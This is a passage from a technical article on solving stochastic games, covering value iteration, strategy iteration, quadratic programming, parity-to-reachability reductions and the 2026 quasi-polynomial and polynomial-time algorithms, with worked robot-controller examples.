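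1. It ignores every environment edge that leads to a higher lower estimate than the environment's best edge at that vertex.
2. It computes the maximal end components of the remaining graph.
3. In each component T, it finds the controller's best exit, the largest upper estimate over all moves by which the controller can leave T.
4. It lowers the upper estimate of every vertex in T to this number, if it was higher.

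Lowering the estimate is safe for any end component, even one that step 1 identified wrongly. The environment can choose to stay in T, and a play that stays there forever never reaches the target. The controller therefore has to leave eventually and can't do better than its best exit. If the controller has no exit, the best exit counts as 0.

When waiting is possible at s0, the first update lowers the upper estimate at c1 to 0.9. This makes 0.9 the best exit value from {s0}, so the upper estimate at s0 immediately falls to 0.9 too. The lower estimate reaches 0.9 at the second update. In the dispatcher example, the algorithm first lowers all three upper estimates to 0.5. Once the lower estimate at r exceeds the one at q, the algorithm ignores the edge from p to r, finds the component {p, q} and lowers its upper estimates to 0.4.

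*Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the upper sequence can get stuck only in end components where the environment's best exit has a higher value than the controller's. Neither player then wants to leave at the inflated estimate. If the dispatcher could also end the game at p with a success probability of 0.3, it would do so, and the estimates would converge without repair. The article also corrects a 2018 lemma stating that the extra solutions can be constant across the component. In general they can't, because one exit may lead partly to another vertex of the same component.

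The time the guarantee adds depends on how many components there are to recompute and lower. In the 2018 experiments, a model of a small electricity grid with 62,245 states took 8 seconds with or without the upper bound. A cloud-computing model with 34,954 states took 59 seconds with the bound and 6 without it, because it had 17,477 such components.

Kelmendi and colleagues also tested a version that simulates plays, choosing moves that look promising under the current bounds, and updates only the states it visits. It solved the cloud model in 4 seconds after visiting 570 states, but was slower than the ordinary version on the grid model.

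The values alone don't give the controller a strategy. At s0, waiting has the same value as going direct, so the controller again has to choose a best edge that makes progress, or randomise among its best edges. The environment can use any edge to a successor of lowest value, as the proof of the least solution showed.

### Improving a strategy step by step

Strategy iteration computes a sequence of controller strategies instead of a sequence of estimates:

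1. Choose a pure memoryless strategy σ for the controller.
2. Fix σ in the graph and solve the Markov decision process that the environment then faces. This gives the probability x(v) that σ guarantees from each vertex v.
3. At each controller vertex, switch to the successor with the highest x, but only if it is strictly better than the current one.
4. If step 3 changed nothing, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new strategy.

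If the robot starts with "always direct" in the original corridor, step 2 gives 0.9 at s0. The vehicle's best response from e is to block, so e and c2 get 0.95. The detour therefore looks better than the direct route, and the robot switches. For "always detour", step 2 solves x = ½ + ½x, which gives exactly 1. No further switch improves the robot's chance of winning, so the algorithm stops after two evaluations, whereas value iteration never reaches 1.

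Each new strategy is at least as good as the last at every vertex and better at some vertex. There are finitely many pure memoryless strategies, so the process ends. When it does, x satisfies the optimality equations. The value is the least solution of these equations, so x is at least the value. It is also at most the value, because a single strategy guarantees x.

The equations in step 2 can have more than one solution, and only the least is correct. For a robot that always waits at s0, the equation is x(s0) = x(s0), and its least solution is 0. Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games*, avoid this problem by starting with a strategy under which the play ends at the target or at a vertex of value 0 with probability 1. They also point out that step 2 doesn't need exact numbers. An algorithm can safely switch to an edge as soon as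 its lower bound is above the upper bounds for the others.

### One optimisation problem

Quadratic programming treats all the equations together. Its constraints say that x is at least as large as at each successor of a controller vertex, at most as large as at each successor of an environment vertex, and equal to the average at a chance vertex. For each player's vertex v with successors a and b, the quantity to minimise contains the term

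(x(v) − x(a))·(x(v) − x(b)).

Under the constraints, both factors have the same sign or one of them is 0, so no term is negative. The sum is 0 exactly when every x(v) equals x at one of its successors, which means that x solves the optimality equations. In the original corridor, with crash fixed at 0, the program minimises

(x(s0) − 0.9)·(x(s0) − x(e)) + (x(e) − 1)·(x(e) − x(c2)).

If x(s0) were 0.9, then x(c2) would be 0.95 and x(e) would be at most 0.9, so the second product would be positive. The sum is 0 only if x(s0), x(e) and x(c2) are all 1.

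Condon's original version allows only two edges per vertex and probabilities of ½, and requires that the game have no end components other than absorbing vertices. Adding a small probability ε of ending the play after each move brings any game into this form. But ε must be below (1/4)^n for a game with n vertices, and for n = 27 this is already smaller than the precision of ordinary floating-point numbers.

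Křetínský and colleagues drop all these restrictions. For a vertex with more than two edges, they multiply one factor per edge, so the program is no longer quadratic. For an end component that contains vertices of both players, they add constraints that describe what each pair of memoryless strategies inside it achieves. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the size of the component.

### How the methods compare in practice

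Křetínský and colleagues ran 23 variants of the three methods on 34 models. The models were case studies from the model checker PRISM-games, models of robots moving on grids, and examples they built or chose to be difficult. The largest had 480,464 states. Each run had a 15-minute limit, and value iteration had to reach a precision of one in a million.

The table gives running times in seconds for some of the more revealing models. A dash means no result within the limit. The ordered version solves the strongly connected components of the graph one at a time, starting from those nearest the end of the play.

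| Model | States | Maximal end components | Value iteration with bounds | Strategy iteration | Strategy iteration, ordered | Quadratic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two_inv | 172,240 | 0 | 13 | 19 | 13 | – |
| cloud6 | 34,954 | 2,176 | 2 | <1 | <1 | – |
| AV15_2 | 480,464 | 6 | – | 825 | – | – |
| MulMec_e3 | 3,002 | 1,000 | 151 | – | 3 | 7 |
| BigMec_e4 | 20,003 | 1 | 226 | – | – | – |
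| hm_30 | 61 | 0 | – | – | – | <1 |

On most realistic models, value iteration with bounds and strategy iteration took about the same time. Nearly all their variants solved between 26 and 31 of the 34 models. Condon's original quadratic program solved 3, the version in the table solved 19, and the version with products of more than two factors solved about 25.

The structure of a model mattered more than its size. Value iteration and strategy iteration each took at most 2 seconds on a grid model with 480,464 states and a simpler requirement, but both failed on hm_30, which has 61 states. Haddad and Monmege designed hm_30, a Markov chain with many loops and a tiny probability of getting through, to be hard for value iteration. Strategy iteration failed on it only because PRISM-games evaluated each strategy by value iteration. The quadratic program solved hm_30, but gave a wrong answer when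 the chain was one step longer and its probabilities became too small for the solver.

BigMec is the dispatcher's choice with q and r replaced by two long chains of controller vertices. One component with 201 states was too large for the quadratic program. MulMec is a chain of many three-state components, which the quadratic program handles easily.

Plain value iteration was off by more than 0.1 on three models. Adding the upper bound usually took little extra time, for example 14 seconds instead of 13 on two_inv. On BigMec_e4 it raised the time from 161 to 856 seconds, and lowering the estimates only at every hundredth update reduced this to 226. On MulMec_e3 the same shortcut raised the time from 36 to 151 seconds. The simulation-based version ran out of time on many models, so its success on the cloud model in 2018 doesn't carry over to games in general.

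Solving the graph part by part also had mixed results. It cut the time for strategy iteration on MulMec_e3 from 56 to 3 seconds when an exact method evaluated the strategies. But with value iteration, the small errors from each part accumulated, and from the fifteenth part on, the progress per update was below machine precision.

These results suggest using value iteration with bounds by default and trying strategy iteration when the bounds stop improving. They come from one implementation and predate the 2026 algorithms with better worst-case bounds.

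Later work has mostly refined value iteration. For these games, PRISM-games 3.0 offered only versions of value iteration without a guarantee. In 2024, Meggendorfer and Weininger extended the Partial Exploration Tool (PET) to stochastic games, using lower and upper bounds. In 2023, they and Křetínský had generalised the stopping rule to objectives such as total reward and long-run average reward. Phalakarn and Hasuo explain that this general method repeatedly fixes a promising strategy for one player and solves the Markov decision process that remains for the other.

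*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) adapts a method that can converge much faster. For each vertex, the method tracks the probability that the play has reached the target within k moves and the probability that it is still undecided. At the door, these are 0.001 and 0.998 after one attempt. The value therefore satisfies x = 0.001 + 0.998x, which gives ½ after one update instead of thousands.

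End components cause the same difficulty here. If the robot waits at s0, the play remains undecided with probability 1 and the upper bound stays at 1. The 2018 algorithm lowers the bound to that of the best exit, but this is no longer enough, so the 2025 method finds a set of best exits for each component.

### Parity objectives need more than the almost-sure region

In a Markov decision process, where only the controller has choices, we can compute the value of a parity objective by finding the almost-sure winning region and then the best probability of reaching it. This works because, with probability 1, winning plays settle in end components whose highest priority is even, and all of these components lie in the almost-sure region. The method can fail when an opponent also has choices.

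In a game, the environment can make this calculation give the wrong value. Consider the patrol game in which a failed repair destroys the robot. The almost-sure winning region contains only the vertex fixed. If the person never triggers the alarm, the play stays in the hall forever, so the controller can't guarantee any positive probability of reaching fixed from there, and the calculation gives 0. But the robot wins that play, since the hall has priority 2. The person does better by triggering the alarm, so the value at the hall is ½.

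Fixing an optimal memoryless strategy for the environment turns the game into a Markov decision process. The correct value is the highest probability of reaching the almost-sure region of that process. If the person always triggers the alarm, this region is again {fixed}, and the robot reaches it from the hall with probability ½. However, an algorithm can't simply run the two calculations in sequence, because it doesn't know the environment's optimal strategy in advance.

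Before 2026, tools that computed parity values used strategy iteration. The steps are the same as for reachability, except that each evaluation solves a Markov decision process with a parity objective. Phalakarn and Hasuo report that these evaluations took more than half the running time in Hahn and colleagues' experiments.

### From parity to reachability in one step

Raphaël Berthon, Joost-Pieter Katoen and Zihan Zhou's *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* replaces the priorities with small probabilities of ending the play. The new game has two absorbing vertices, win and lose, and the controller tries to reach win. Before entering a vertex v of priority p, the play passes through a chance vertex. From there, it moves with probability α(p) to win if p is even or to lose if p is odd, and with probability 1 − α(p) it continues to v.

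Higher priorities get much larger probabilities α(p), so the highest priority that keeps recurring almost always decides where the play ends. If the person in the patrol game stays quiet forever, only priority 2 recurs and the play reaches win with probability 1. If the person keeps triggering the alarm and the robot keeps restarting, priorities 2 and 3 alternate, and the play ends at lose with probability close to 1 because α(3) is far larger than α(2).

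The proof compares the two games under each pair of pure memoryless strategies, which turns both into Markov chains. It needs three estimates:

- All α(p) are so small that the play very probably settles in a bottom component before it reaches win or lose.
- The ratio between α(p) and α(p − 1) is so large that, within a bottom component, the play very probably ends where the highest priority sends it.
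- If two pairs of strategies give different values from the same vertex of the original game, these values differ by more than 1/((n!)²·M^(2n²)), where n is the number of vertices and M the largest denominator of a transition probability.

The last estimate follows from Cramer's rule, which expresses each unknown in a linear system as a quotient of determinants. Together, the estimates ensure that the new game never reverses the order of two strategies with different values. Every optimal strategy of the new game is therefore also optimal in the original game. The values of the two games can differ slightly, so the last step fixes the optimal strategies in the original game and computes its value.

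The probabilities have to be extremely small. One valid choice is α(p) = X^−(D − p + 1), where D is, as before, the smallest even number not below any priority, and X is of the order of 16·(n!)²·M^(2n² + n). For a game with six vertices and probabilities in tenths, as in the corridor, X exceeds 10^84. Such numbers can still be written in binary with only polynomially many digits, and the whole new game has size O(n⁵·log M).

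This makes the reduction polynomial, so any polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would also solve stochastic parity games in polynomial time. Earlier reductions went through games with average and discounted payoffs.

The reduction was published without experiments, and its inventors doubt that it is practical. Ordinary value iteration would be a particularly poor choice for the new game, because a play that circles through low priorities takes an extremely large number of moves to reach a win or a loss. Exact methods avoid this problem but have to calculate with numbers that are hundreds or thousands of digits long.

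### Value iteration for parity

Phalakarn and Hasuo's algorithm, from July 2026, works directly on the parity game. Parity values also satisfy the optimality equations, except that there is no target whose value is set to 1. But they are generally neither the least nor the greatest solution of these equations. In the patrol game with the destructible robot, setting every vertex to 0 or every vertex to 1 solves the equations, while the true values are 1 at *fixed*, 0 at *broken* and ½ at the other three vertices.

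The algorithm keeps a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, starting from 0 and 1, and uses qualitative analysis to correct them. Each round has four steps:

1. Update both bounds with the optimality equations.
2. Keep only the controller's edges that are best according to u and the environment's edges that are best according to ℓ.
3. In this smaller game, compute the vertices from which each player wins almost surely.
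4. Within each of these two regions, look for maximal end components that no remaining edge leaves for another part of the region. Where the controller wins by staying, raise ℓ to the value of the environment's best exit. Where the environment wins by staying, lower u to the value of the controller's best exit.

The best exit counts as 1 if the environment has no exit and as 0 if the controller has none. The algorithm stops when the bounds at the start vertex differ by at most 2ε and returns their midpoint.

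On the patrol game, this takes three rounds. Each entry gives the lower and the upper bound at the end of the round.

| Round | hall | alarm | c | fixed | broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, ½ | 0, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first round settles the two absorbing vertices. In the second, the upper bound falls to ½ at c but stays at 1 at the hall, so restarting has a higher upper bound for the robot than the repair. If the robot only restarts, the person wins by triggering the alarm forever. The hall and the alarm therefore form an end component that the robot has to leave. The only exit is the repair, which has value ½, so the algorithm lowers the upper bounds at the hall and the alarm to ½.

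In the third round, the lower bound rises to ½ at the alarm but is still 0 at the hall, so staying quiet looks better to the person, but the robot wins if the hall stays quiet forever. The person's only exit is to trigger the alarm, which has value ½, so the lower bound at the hall rises to ½. The shortcut through the almost-sure region omits this step.

For a reachability objective, only the environment can gain by staying in an end component outside the target, so only the upper bound needs correction. With a parity objective, either player may win by staying, so the algorithm must correct both bounds.

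Both bounds are correct after every round, so the answer is right whenever the algorithm stops. The proof that it always stops has a gap because it assumes that, late in the run, step 2 keeps the same edges as it would for the limits of the bounds. This can fail if two edges have the same value in the limit but one is slightly ahead in every round, as with the dispatcher's two equal exits. Phalakarn and Hasuo report no experiments, so it is unknown whether repeating the qualitative analysis takes less computation than solving the Markov decision processes in strategy iteration.

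## How hard these games are to solve

Value iteration can need exponentially many updates, and strategy iteration passes through exponentially many strategies on some specially built games. For more than thirty years, nobody knew whether another algorithm could compute the value of every simple stochastic game in polynomial time. In October 2026, new algorithms reduced the worst-case time to quasi-polynomial, and a method published in late November reduces it to polynomial.

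### Short certificates for both answers

The threshold problem asks whether the value at a given vertex is at least λ. It is in NP and coNP because each player's pure memoryless optimal strategy is a short certificate. To check a controller strategy σ, an algorithm deletes the controller's other edges. The environment then faces a Markov decision process in which it tries to make the probability x(v) of reaching the target as small as possible. Linear programming finds this minimum by maximising the sum of all x(v) under these constraints:

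- x(v) = 1 if v is in the target, and x(v) = 0 if the environment can avoid the target with probability 1 from v;
- x(v) = x(σ(v)) at every other controller vertex;
- x(v) ≤ x(w) for every edge from an environment vertex v to a vertex w;
- x(v) is the weighted average over the successors of v if v belongs to chance.

An algorithm can check an environment strategy in the same way. In the corridor with waiting at e, "always direct" proves that the value at s0 is at least 0.9. The vehicle's strategy "always wait" proves that the value is below 0.95, because the probability of arriving under the best response to it is 0.9. For a parity objective, the check must also find the end components in which each player wins. This also takes polynomial time.

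Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) point out in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* that the certificates can even be unique if they give the values of a slightly modified game, whose equations have only one solution, instead of a strategy. NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, could be in coNP only if NP and coNP were equal, which few researchers expect. Since the threshold problem is in coNP, it is unlikely to be NP-complete, but this does not provide a fast algorithm.

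Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method gave linear programming a polynomial-time algorithm. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this bound is only weakly polynomial, meaning the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the input. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, that number depends only on the number of variables and constraints. OpenAI published such an algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026, and part of its construction is also useful for games.

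### Reachability, parity and rewards

In many games, each edge carries a numerical reward, and the controller tries to make the rewards large. The outcome of a mean-payoff game is the long-run average reward per move. The outcome of a discounted game is r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where rᵢ is the reward of move i and the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. If a play alternates between rewards 1 and 0, its mean payoff is ½. Its discounted payoff, multiplied by 1 − β to make the two comparable, is 1/(1 + β), which is 0.526 for β = 0.9 and 0.5025 for β = 0.99.

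Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, rely on a theorem that Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of stochastic reachability, parity, mean-payoff and discounted games yields one for the other three. The following reductions connect them:

- **From reachability to mean payoff.** The target's self-loop gets reward 1 and every other edge gets 0, so the average is 1 if the play reaches the target and 0 otherwise.
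- **From mean payoff to discounted payoff.** If β is close enough to 1, optimal strategies for the discounted game are also optimal for the mean payoff.
- **From discounted payoff to reachability.** After scaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, one lets the play stop with probability 1 − β after each move. If it stops after a move with reward r, the controller wins with probability r. The probability of winning is then the discounted payoff times 1 − β.
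- **Between reachability and parity.** Reachability is a special case of parity, and the reduction from the previous section, which ends the play with small probabilities, leads back.

The second reduction can require a discount factor β exponentially close to 1. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) cites an example with one player and a single chance vertex. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick had proved that strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed β, but their bound grows with 1/(1 − β), so it becomes exponential after this reduction.

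### Objectives that are harder than parity

Some specifications are easier to write with richer objectives, but the threshold problem then becomes harder.

| Objective | The controller wins if | Threshold problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rabin, k pairs of sets | for at least one pair, the play visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often | NP-complete |
| Streett, k pairs of sets | for every pair, infinitely many visits to the first set come with infinitely many to the second | coNP-complete |
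| Muller | the colours that recur infinitely often form one of the listed sets | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL formula | the play satisfies the formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Chatterjee and Henzinger's survey gives the results for the first three. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, contains both NP and coNP.

For a Rabin objective, the controller still has a pure memoryless optimal strategy, which serves as a certificate for a "yes". The environment has the complementary objective, a Streett objective, and may need memory, so there is no equally short certificate for a "no". If the controller has the Streett objective instead, it may need memory, and the environment's pure memoryless optimal strategy is a certificate for a "no". The patrol robot that has to alternate between two docks has a Streett objective, with one pair for each dock.

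For LTL, the upper bound follows from the translation into a parity game with doubly exponentially many vertices, because a polynomial of a doubly exponential number is still doubly exponential.

These classifications still hold after the results of 2026 because P versus NP remains unsolved, as Fortnow (2026) noted in November in *Another Step Towards Optiland*. The exponential time hypothesis stated that testing whether a logical formula with n variables is satisfiable takes time exponential in n. An algorithm published in October refuted it, so proofs that rely on it no longer establish more precise lower bounds, for Rabin games or any other problem.

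A Rabin objective with few pairs is still manageable. A standard automaton that stores an ordering of the k pairs turns it into a parity objective but enlarges the graph by a factor of roughly k!, which is 6 for three pairs and about 3.6 million for ten.

### The bounds before 2026

Condon proved in 1992 that the threshold problem for simple stochastic games is in NP and coNP. The first algorithms proven to run in subexponential time were randomised. Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, traces them to Ludwig's 1995 work, which adapted a randomised algorithm for linear programming.

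Random-Action-Removal starts with any pure memoryless strategy for one player. It removes a random edge that the strategy doesn't use and solves the smaller game recursively. If switching to the removed edge wouldn't improve the resulting strategy, that strategy is optimal for the whole game. Otherwise, the algorithm makes the switch and repeats the process on the whole game with the improved strategy.

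If the player has n vertices with two edges each, the expected number of improvements is at most e^(2√n). For n = 100, that is about 485 million, while the player has 2^100 (about 10^30) strategies. Zwick's analysis of July 2026 extends this to vertices with more edges. With m edges in total, the bound is e^O(√(n·ln(m/n))), the same as for a much more complicated algorithm from 2015.

In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for parity games without chance. It also applies to almost-sure winning in stochastic parity games, using the gadget that replaces chance vertices. However, it doesn't compute values, and later variants of the method did not carry over to mean-payoff games. The best general bound for computing values therefore still came from the randomised algorithms.

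### Values as fixed points

The algorithms of 2026 start from the fact that the update used in value iteration is nonexpansive. This update, T, replaces the estimate at each vertex with the right-hand side of its optimality equation. Nonexpansive means that if two lists of estimates differ by at most r at every vertex, their updates also differ by at most r. T has this property because a maximum, minimum or average changes by at most r when its inputs do. A solution of the equations is a fixed point of T, a list of estimates that T doesn't change.

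If the game is modified so that play ends in failure with a small probability γ before each move, each update multiplies the largest difference between two sets of value estimates by at most 1 − γ. The update map is then a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, which gives the values of the modified game. Repeated updates approach this point, but the number of updates needed grows with 1/γ, and 1/γ may be exponential in the size of the game.

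A faster algorithm has to choose its estimates better. In the black-box version of the problem, the algorithm can submit any list x of k estimates and receive f(x), where f is an unknown nonexpansive map. Chen, Li and Yannakakis showed that a point that f moves by at most ε in every coordinate can be found with a number of queries proportional to k·log(1/ε). But their original method chose each query by brute force, which could take (1/ε)^k steps.

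A decomposition theorem from 2026 combines a fixed-point algorithm for *a* coordinates with one for *b* coordinates to handle a function *f* on *a* + *b* coordinates. The outer algorithm searches over the *b* coordinates. For each of its queries, the inner algorithm keeps these coordinates fixed and finds an approximate fixed point in the other *a*. The outer algorithm then receives the *b* coordinates of *f*'s value at the resulting point.

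The function f may have several approximate fixed points for the same outer query, and choosing inconsistently between them could make the answers look as if they came from an expansive map. To prevent this, the inner algorithm keeps each new point no farther from any earlier point than the corresponding outer queries are from each other. Each of these conditions confines the new point to a box. Any two of these boxes overlap, and boxes with parallel sides that overlap in pairs always have a common point, so the inner algorithm can always satisfy all the conditions.

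Feodorov and Haslebacher used this theorem to obtain the first subexponential algorithm for the problem. They divide the k coordinates into about √k blocks of √k coordinates each. On a single block, an algorithm that makes few queries but needs exponential computing time takes time exponential only in √k. Combining the blocks multiplies their query counts, so the total number of queries is a polynomial raised to the power of about √k. According to Chen and colleagues, this gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games. It runs in time |G|^O(√n) for a game with n vertices and input size |G|.

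### Quasi-polynomial time in October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The next morning, Fortnow (2026) described them in *Open No More* as potentially more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades. Several concern games, including *Turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games in deterministic quasipolynomial time*, dated 5 October. Lu and colleagues report that its algorithm finds all vertices whose mean payoff is at least 0 in time 2^O(log² L), where L is the total input length in bits.

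This also solves the threshold problem for reachability. After the reduction to mean payoff, subtracting λ from every reward lowers the value at each vertex by λ, so the new value is at least 0 exactly when the probability of reaching the target is at least λ.

With the hidden constant set to 1, the new bound for an input of L = 1,000,000 bits is about 10^120 steps, while 2^L has 301,030 digits. The new bound improves on the older randomised one only for large games. If L were as small as n and all constants were 1, the older bound's 2^√n would be smaller than the new bound's 2^(log² n) for games with fewer than 65,536 vertices, except the very smallest.

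Soleymani and Farina's algorithm, also from October, applies to every nonexpansive map. OpenAI's algorithms for these games also use the fact that T is monotone, so higher estimates never lead to lower updates. For a contraction with d coordinates, Soleymani and Farina's algorithm finds a point within ε of the fixed point in at most (log(1/γε))^(C·log² d) operations, where C is a constant. For simple stochastic games, this is 2^O(log³ n) operations if the number of digits in the transition probabilities is polynomial in n.

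The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point x* and repeatedly shrinks it. If the cube has side D, then in every coordinate x* is at least D/2 from one of the two opposite faces, so the algorithm can move that face inwards by D/8 without excluding x*. Doing this in all coordinates reduces the side to 7D/8. After 104 rounds, the side has shrunk from 1 to less than a millionth.

The hard part is deciding which face to move. Evaluating f at the centre shows whether each coordinate goes up or down, but this direction can be misleading. In the corridor with waiting at e, suppose the current estimates are 0.7 at s0, 0.5 at c1 and 0 at e, where only the estimate at e is correct. The update lowers the estimate at s0 to 0.5, although the true value is 0.9, because the estimate at c1 is even further off.

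Only the coordinate with the largest error is certain to move in the right direction. Suppose the estimate xᵢ is too low by r and no other estimate is off by more than r. Since f is a contraction, f(x) is at most (1 − γ)r away from x* in every coordinate. The new estimate at i is therefore at least x*ᵢ − (1 − γ)r, which is γr higher than the old estimate, x*ᵢ − r.

Soleymani and Farina first construct labels that are reliable only if the fixed point is extremely close to a face. To do this, they sort the coordinates by the length of the corresponding side of the box, which need not be a cube at this stage, and split them into a narrower and a wider half. They fix one half at the centre of the box, solve the problem recursively in the other half, then repeat with the halves swapped.

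The second step uses boosting, a machine learning technique that combines many weak predictions into a strong one. The algorithm computes such labels for many boxes and takes a majority vote. The resulting labels are reliable when the fixed point is within D/8 of a face. If the fixed point lies further inside, either face can move without excluding it.

### Games without chance in strongly polynomial time

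In late November, Lu and colleagues gave a strongly polynomial algorithm for discounted games without chance vertices. The number of operations it needs doesn't depend on the sizes of the rewards or on how close the discount factor β is to 1.

The algorithm keeps a pure memoryless strategy for each player. Fixing one of them leaves a one-player game, which is easy to solve and shows what that strategy guarantees. The controller's strategy gives a lower bound on the value at each vertex, and the environment's gives an upper bound. The algorithm takes the midpoints of these bounds and solves a fixed-point problem around them to find better choices for both players. These choices at least halve the largest gap between the bounds.

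Halving the gaps makes the algorithm strongly polynomial only because the gaps can't take arbitrary values. Otherwise, the number of halvings would normally grow with the number of digits. Each gap is a combination, with small integer coefficients, of numbers from a fixed list of polynomial length. For example, if the list contains only 1 and 10^1000, and the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to at most ten, then a positive gap is either between 1 and 10 or close to a positive multiple of 10^1000. Once the gap falls below the upper range, it is at most 10. In general, there are polynomially many such ranges, and repeated halving takes the gap out of each one after polynomially many rounds, so the gap reaches 0 after polynomially many rounds in total.

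The method that chooses the discount factor for mean-payoff games keeps this count independent of the rewards, so mean-payoff games without chance also have a strongly polynomial algorithm.

Parity games without chance are a special case of mean-payoff games. In a game with n vertices, each edge leaving a vertex of priority p gets the reward (−n)^p. When both players use memoryless strategies, the play eventually repeats a cycle of at most n vertices. If the highest priority p on the cycle is even, one vertex of that priority contributes n^p and the others subtract at most (n − 1)·n^(p−1), so the total is positive. If p is odd, the same calculation with opposite signs gives a negative total. The controller therefore wins the parity game from exactly the vertices where it can guarantee a positive mean payoff.

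In the four-vertex patrol game, hall has priority 2 and reward 16, and alarm has priority 3 and reward −64. An alarm followed by a restart forms a cycle with total reward −48, so the robot loses by repeating it.

This reduction means that parity games without chance can be solved in polynomial time. The gadget extends the result to almost-sure winning in stochastic parity games, because it enlarges the graph only polynomially. Exchanging the players gives positive winning, and treating chance as part of the environment gives sure winning, so all three kinds of qualitative analysis for parity objectives take polynomial time. Model checking for the modal μ-calculus, a logic that can express many verification problems, reduces to parity games and therefore also takes polynomial time.

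### Games with few chance vertices

Lu and colleagues extend their algorithm to games with k chance vertices by eliminating them one at a time. They replace a chance vertex c with a terminal vertex of unknown payoff x and solve the remaining game. They then average the values of c's original successors and subtract x. The result, g(x), decreases as x grows and is 0 exactly when x is the true value at c.

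In the original corridor, let x be the payoff at c2. Leaving the discount factor aside, the value at s0 is the larger of 0.9 and x, so

g(x) = ½ + ½·max(0.9, x) − x.

This is 0 only at x = 1, the value at c2.

The algorithm can find x without searching through numbers, by running the solver for games with one fewer chance vertex and treating x as a symbol. Whenever the solver has to compare two quantities whose order depends on x, the algorithm calculates the payoff at which they are equal and solves the smaller game with that payoff. At s0, for example, the solver has to compare 0.9 with x. They are equal when x = 0.9, and g(0.9) = 0.05 is positive, so x is above 0.9 and the detour is better.

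Every comparison leads to one more run of the smaller solver, so each chance vertex roughly squares the running time. With k chance vertices, the algorithm takes N^O(2^k) operations regardless of the rewards and probabilities, where N is 2 plus the number of vertices and edges. This is polynomial for every fixed k, but with ten chance vertices the exponent contains a factor of 1,024.

For reachability, older algorithms depend less heavily on k. Gimbert and Horn's algorithm tries every ordering of the chance vertices by value, which means about 3.6 million orderings for ten chance vertices. Once the order is known, the best strategy is to force the play to the highest-ranked vertex possible, and the algorithm computes attractors to find where a player can do this.

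Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen's algorithm solves a game with n vertices, k of which are fair coin tosses, in O(k·2^k·(k·log k + n)) time. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, this is about 10.6 million steps if the constant factor is 1. Algorithms that predate 2026 can therefore be useful for synthesizing a controller that faces few random events, such as one with a single unreliable sensor.

### Polynomial time for all simple stochastic games

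*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information among the major results of November. Such an algorithm also follows from Lemma 4 in Lu and colleagues' paper, although they state their main theorem only for a fixed number of chance vertices. The lemma gives an algorithm that, for any nonexpansive map f with d coordinates, finds a point that f moves by at most 2^−q in every coordinate. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and q if f can be evaluated in time polynomial in d and q.

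The lemma uses a search method from OpenAI's *Strongly polynomial linear programming*. Querying a point x shows only whether each coordinate of f(x) is higher or lower than that of x, and only the direction in the coordinate with the largest error is reliable. The search maintains an enormous pool of weighted experts, each of which is a guess at the fixed point's position in a few coordinates. An expert's weight increases when the directions at a query agree with its guess and decreases otherwise.

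The search chooses its proposals so that the total weight never grows, whatever the directions are. If it kept missing the fixed point, the experts with correct guesses would eventually outweigh the entire pool, which is impossible. Experts with similar guesses behave alike, so the algorithm can store the pool as polynomially many groups.

Condon's reduction connects the lemma to simple stochastic games by adding a small probability of stopping. Let n be the number of vertices and β the smallest positive transition probability.

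1. Let the play stop and fail with probability γ before each move. The update becomes a contraction, and its fixed point is the list of values of the modified game.
2. If both players use memoryless strategies in the original game, the play needs at most n/β^n moves on average to enter a set of vertices that it can't leave. The added risk of stopping therefore lowers each value by at most γ·n/β^n.
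3. A point that the contraction moves by at most δ is within δ/γ of the fixed point. Lemma 4 finds such a point in time polynomial in the number of digits of δ.
4. Rounding a close enough estimate gives the exact value, as with value iteration.

If all random moves are fair coin tosses, the values are fractions with denominators of at most 4^n, so two different values are at least 4^(−2n) apart. Choosing γ near 2^(−5n) and δ near 2^(−9n) is then enough. For 100 vertices, the computation needs about 910 binary digits of precision. With this γ, repeated updates could take more than 2^500 steps, while the method in Lemma 4 takes a number of steps polynomial in n. For other transition probabilities, the number of digits needed is also polynomial in the input length.

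The same computation yields an optimal strategy. One deletes a controller edge, solves the game again and puts the edge back if any value has fallen. Once this has been done for every controller edge, each controller vertex has one edge left, and the values are unchanged. This means solving the game at most once per edge.

All simple stochastic games can therefore be solved in polynomial time. The reduction from parity to reachability has polynomial size, so the values of stochastic parity games can also be computed in polynomial time, and Andersson and Miltersen's equivalences extend the result to mean-payoff and discounted games. Soleymani and Farina had observed in October that a polynomial algorithm for contractions would have these consequences. They also note that it would approximate the values of Shapley's discounted games, in which both players move simultaneously. The polynomial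 bound for simple stochastic games depends on the number of digits in the probabilities, unlike the bound for a fixed number of chance vertices, so it is not strongly polynomial.

### Practical speed

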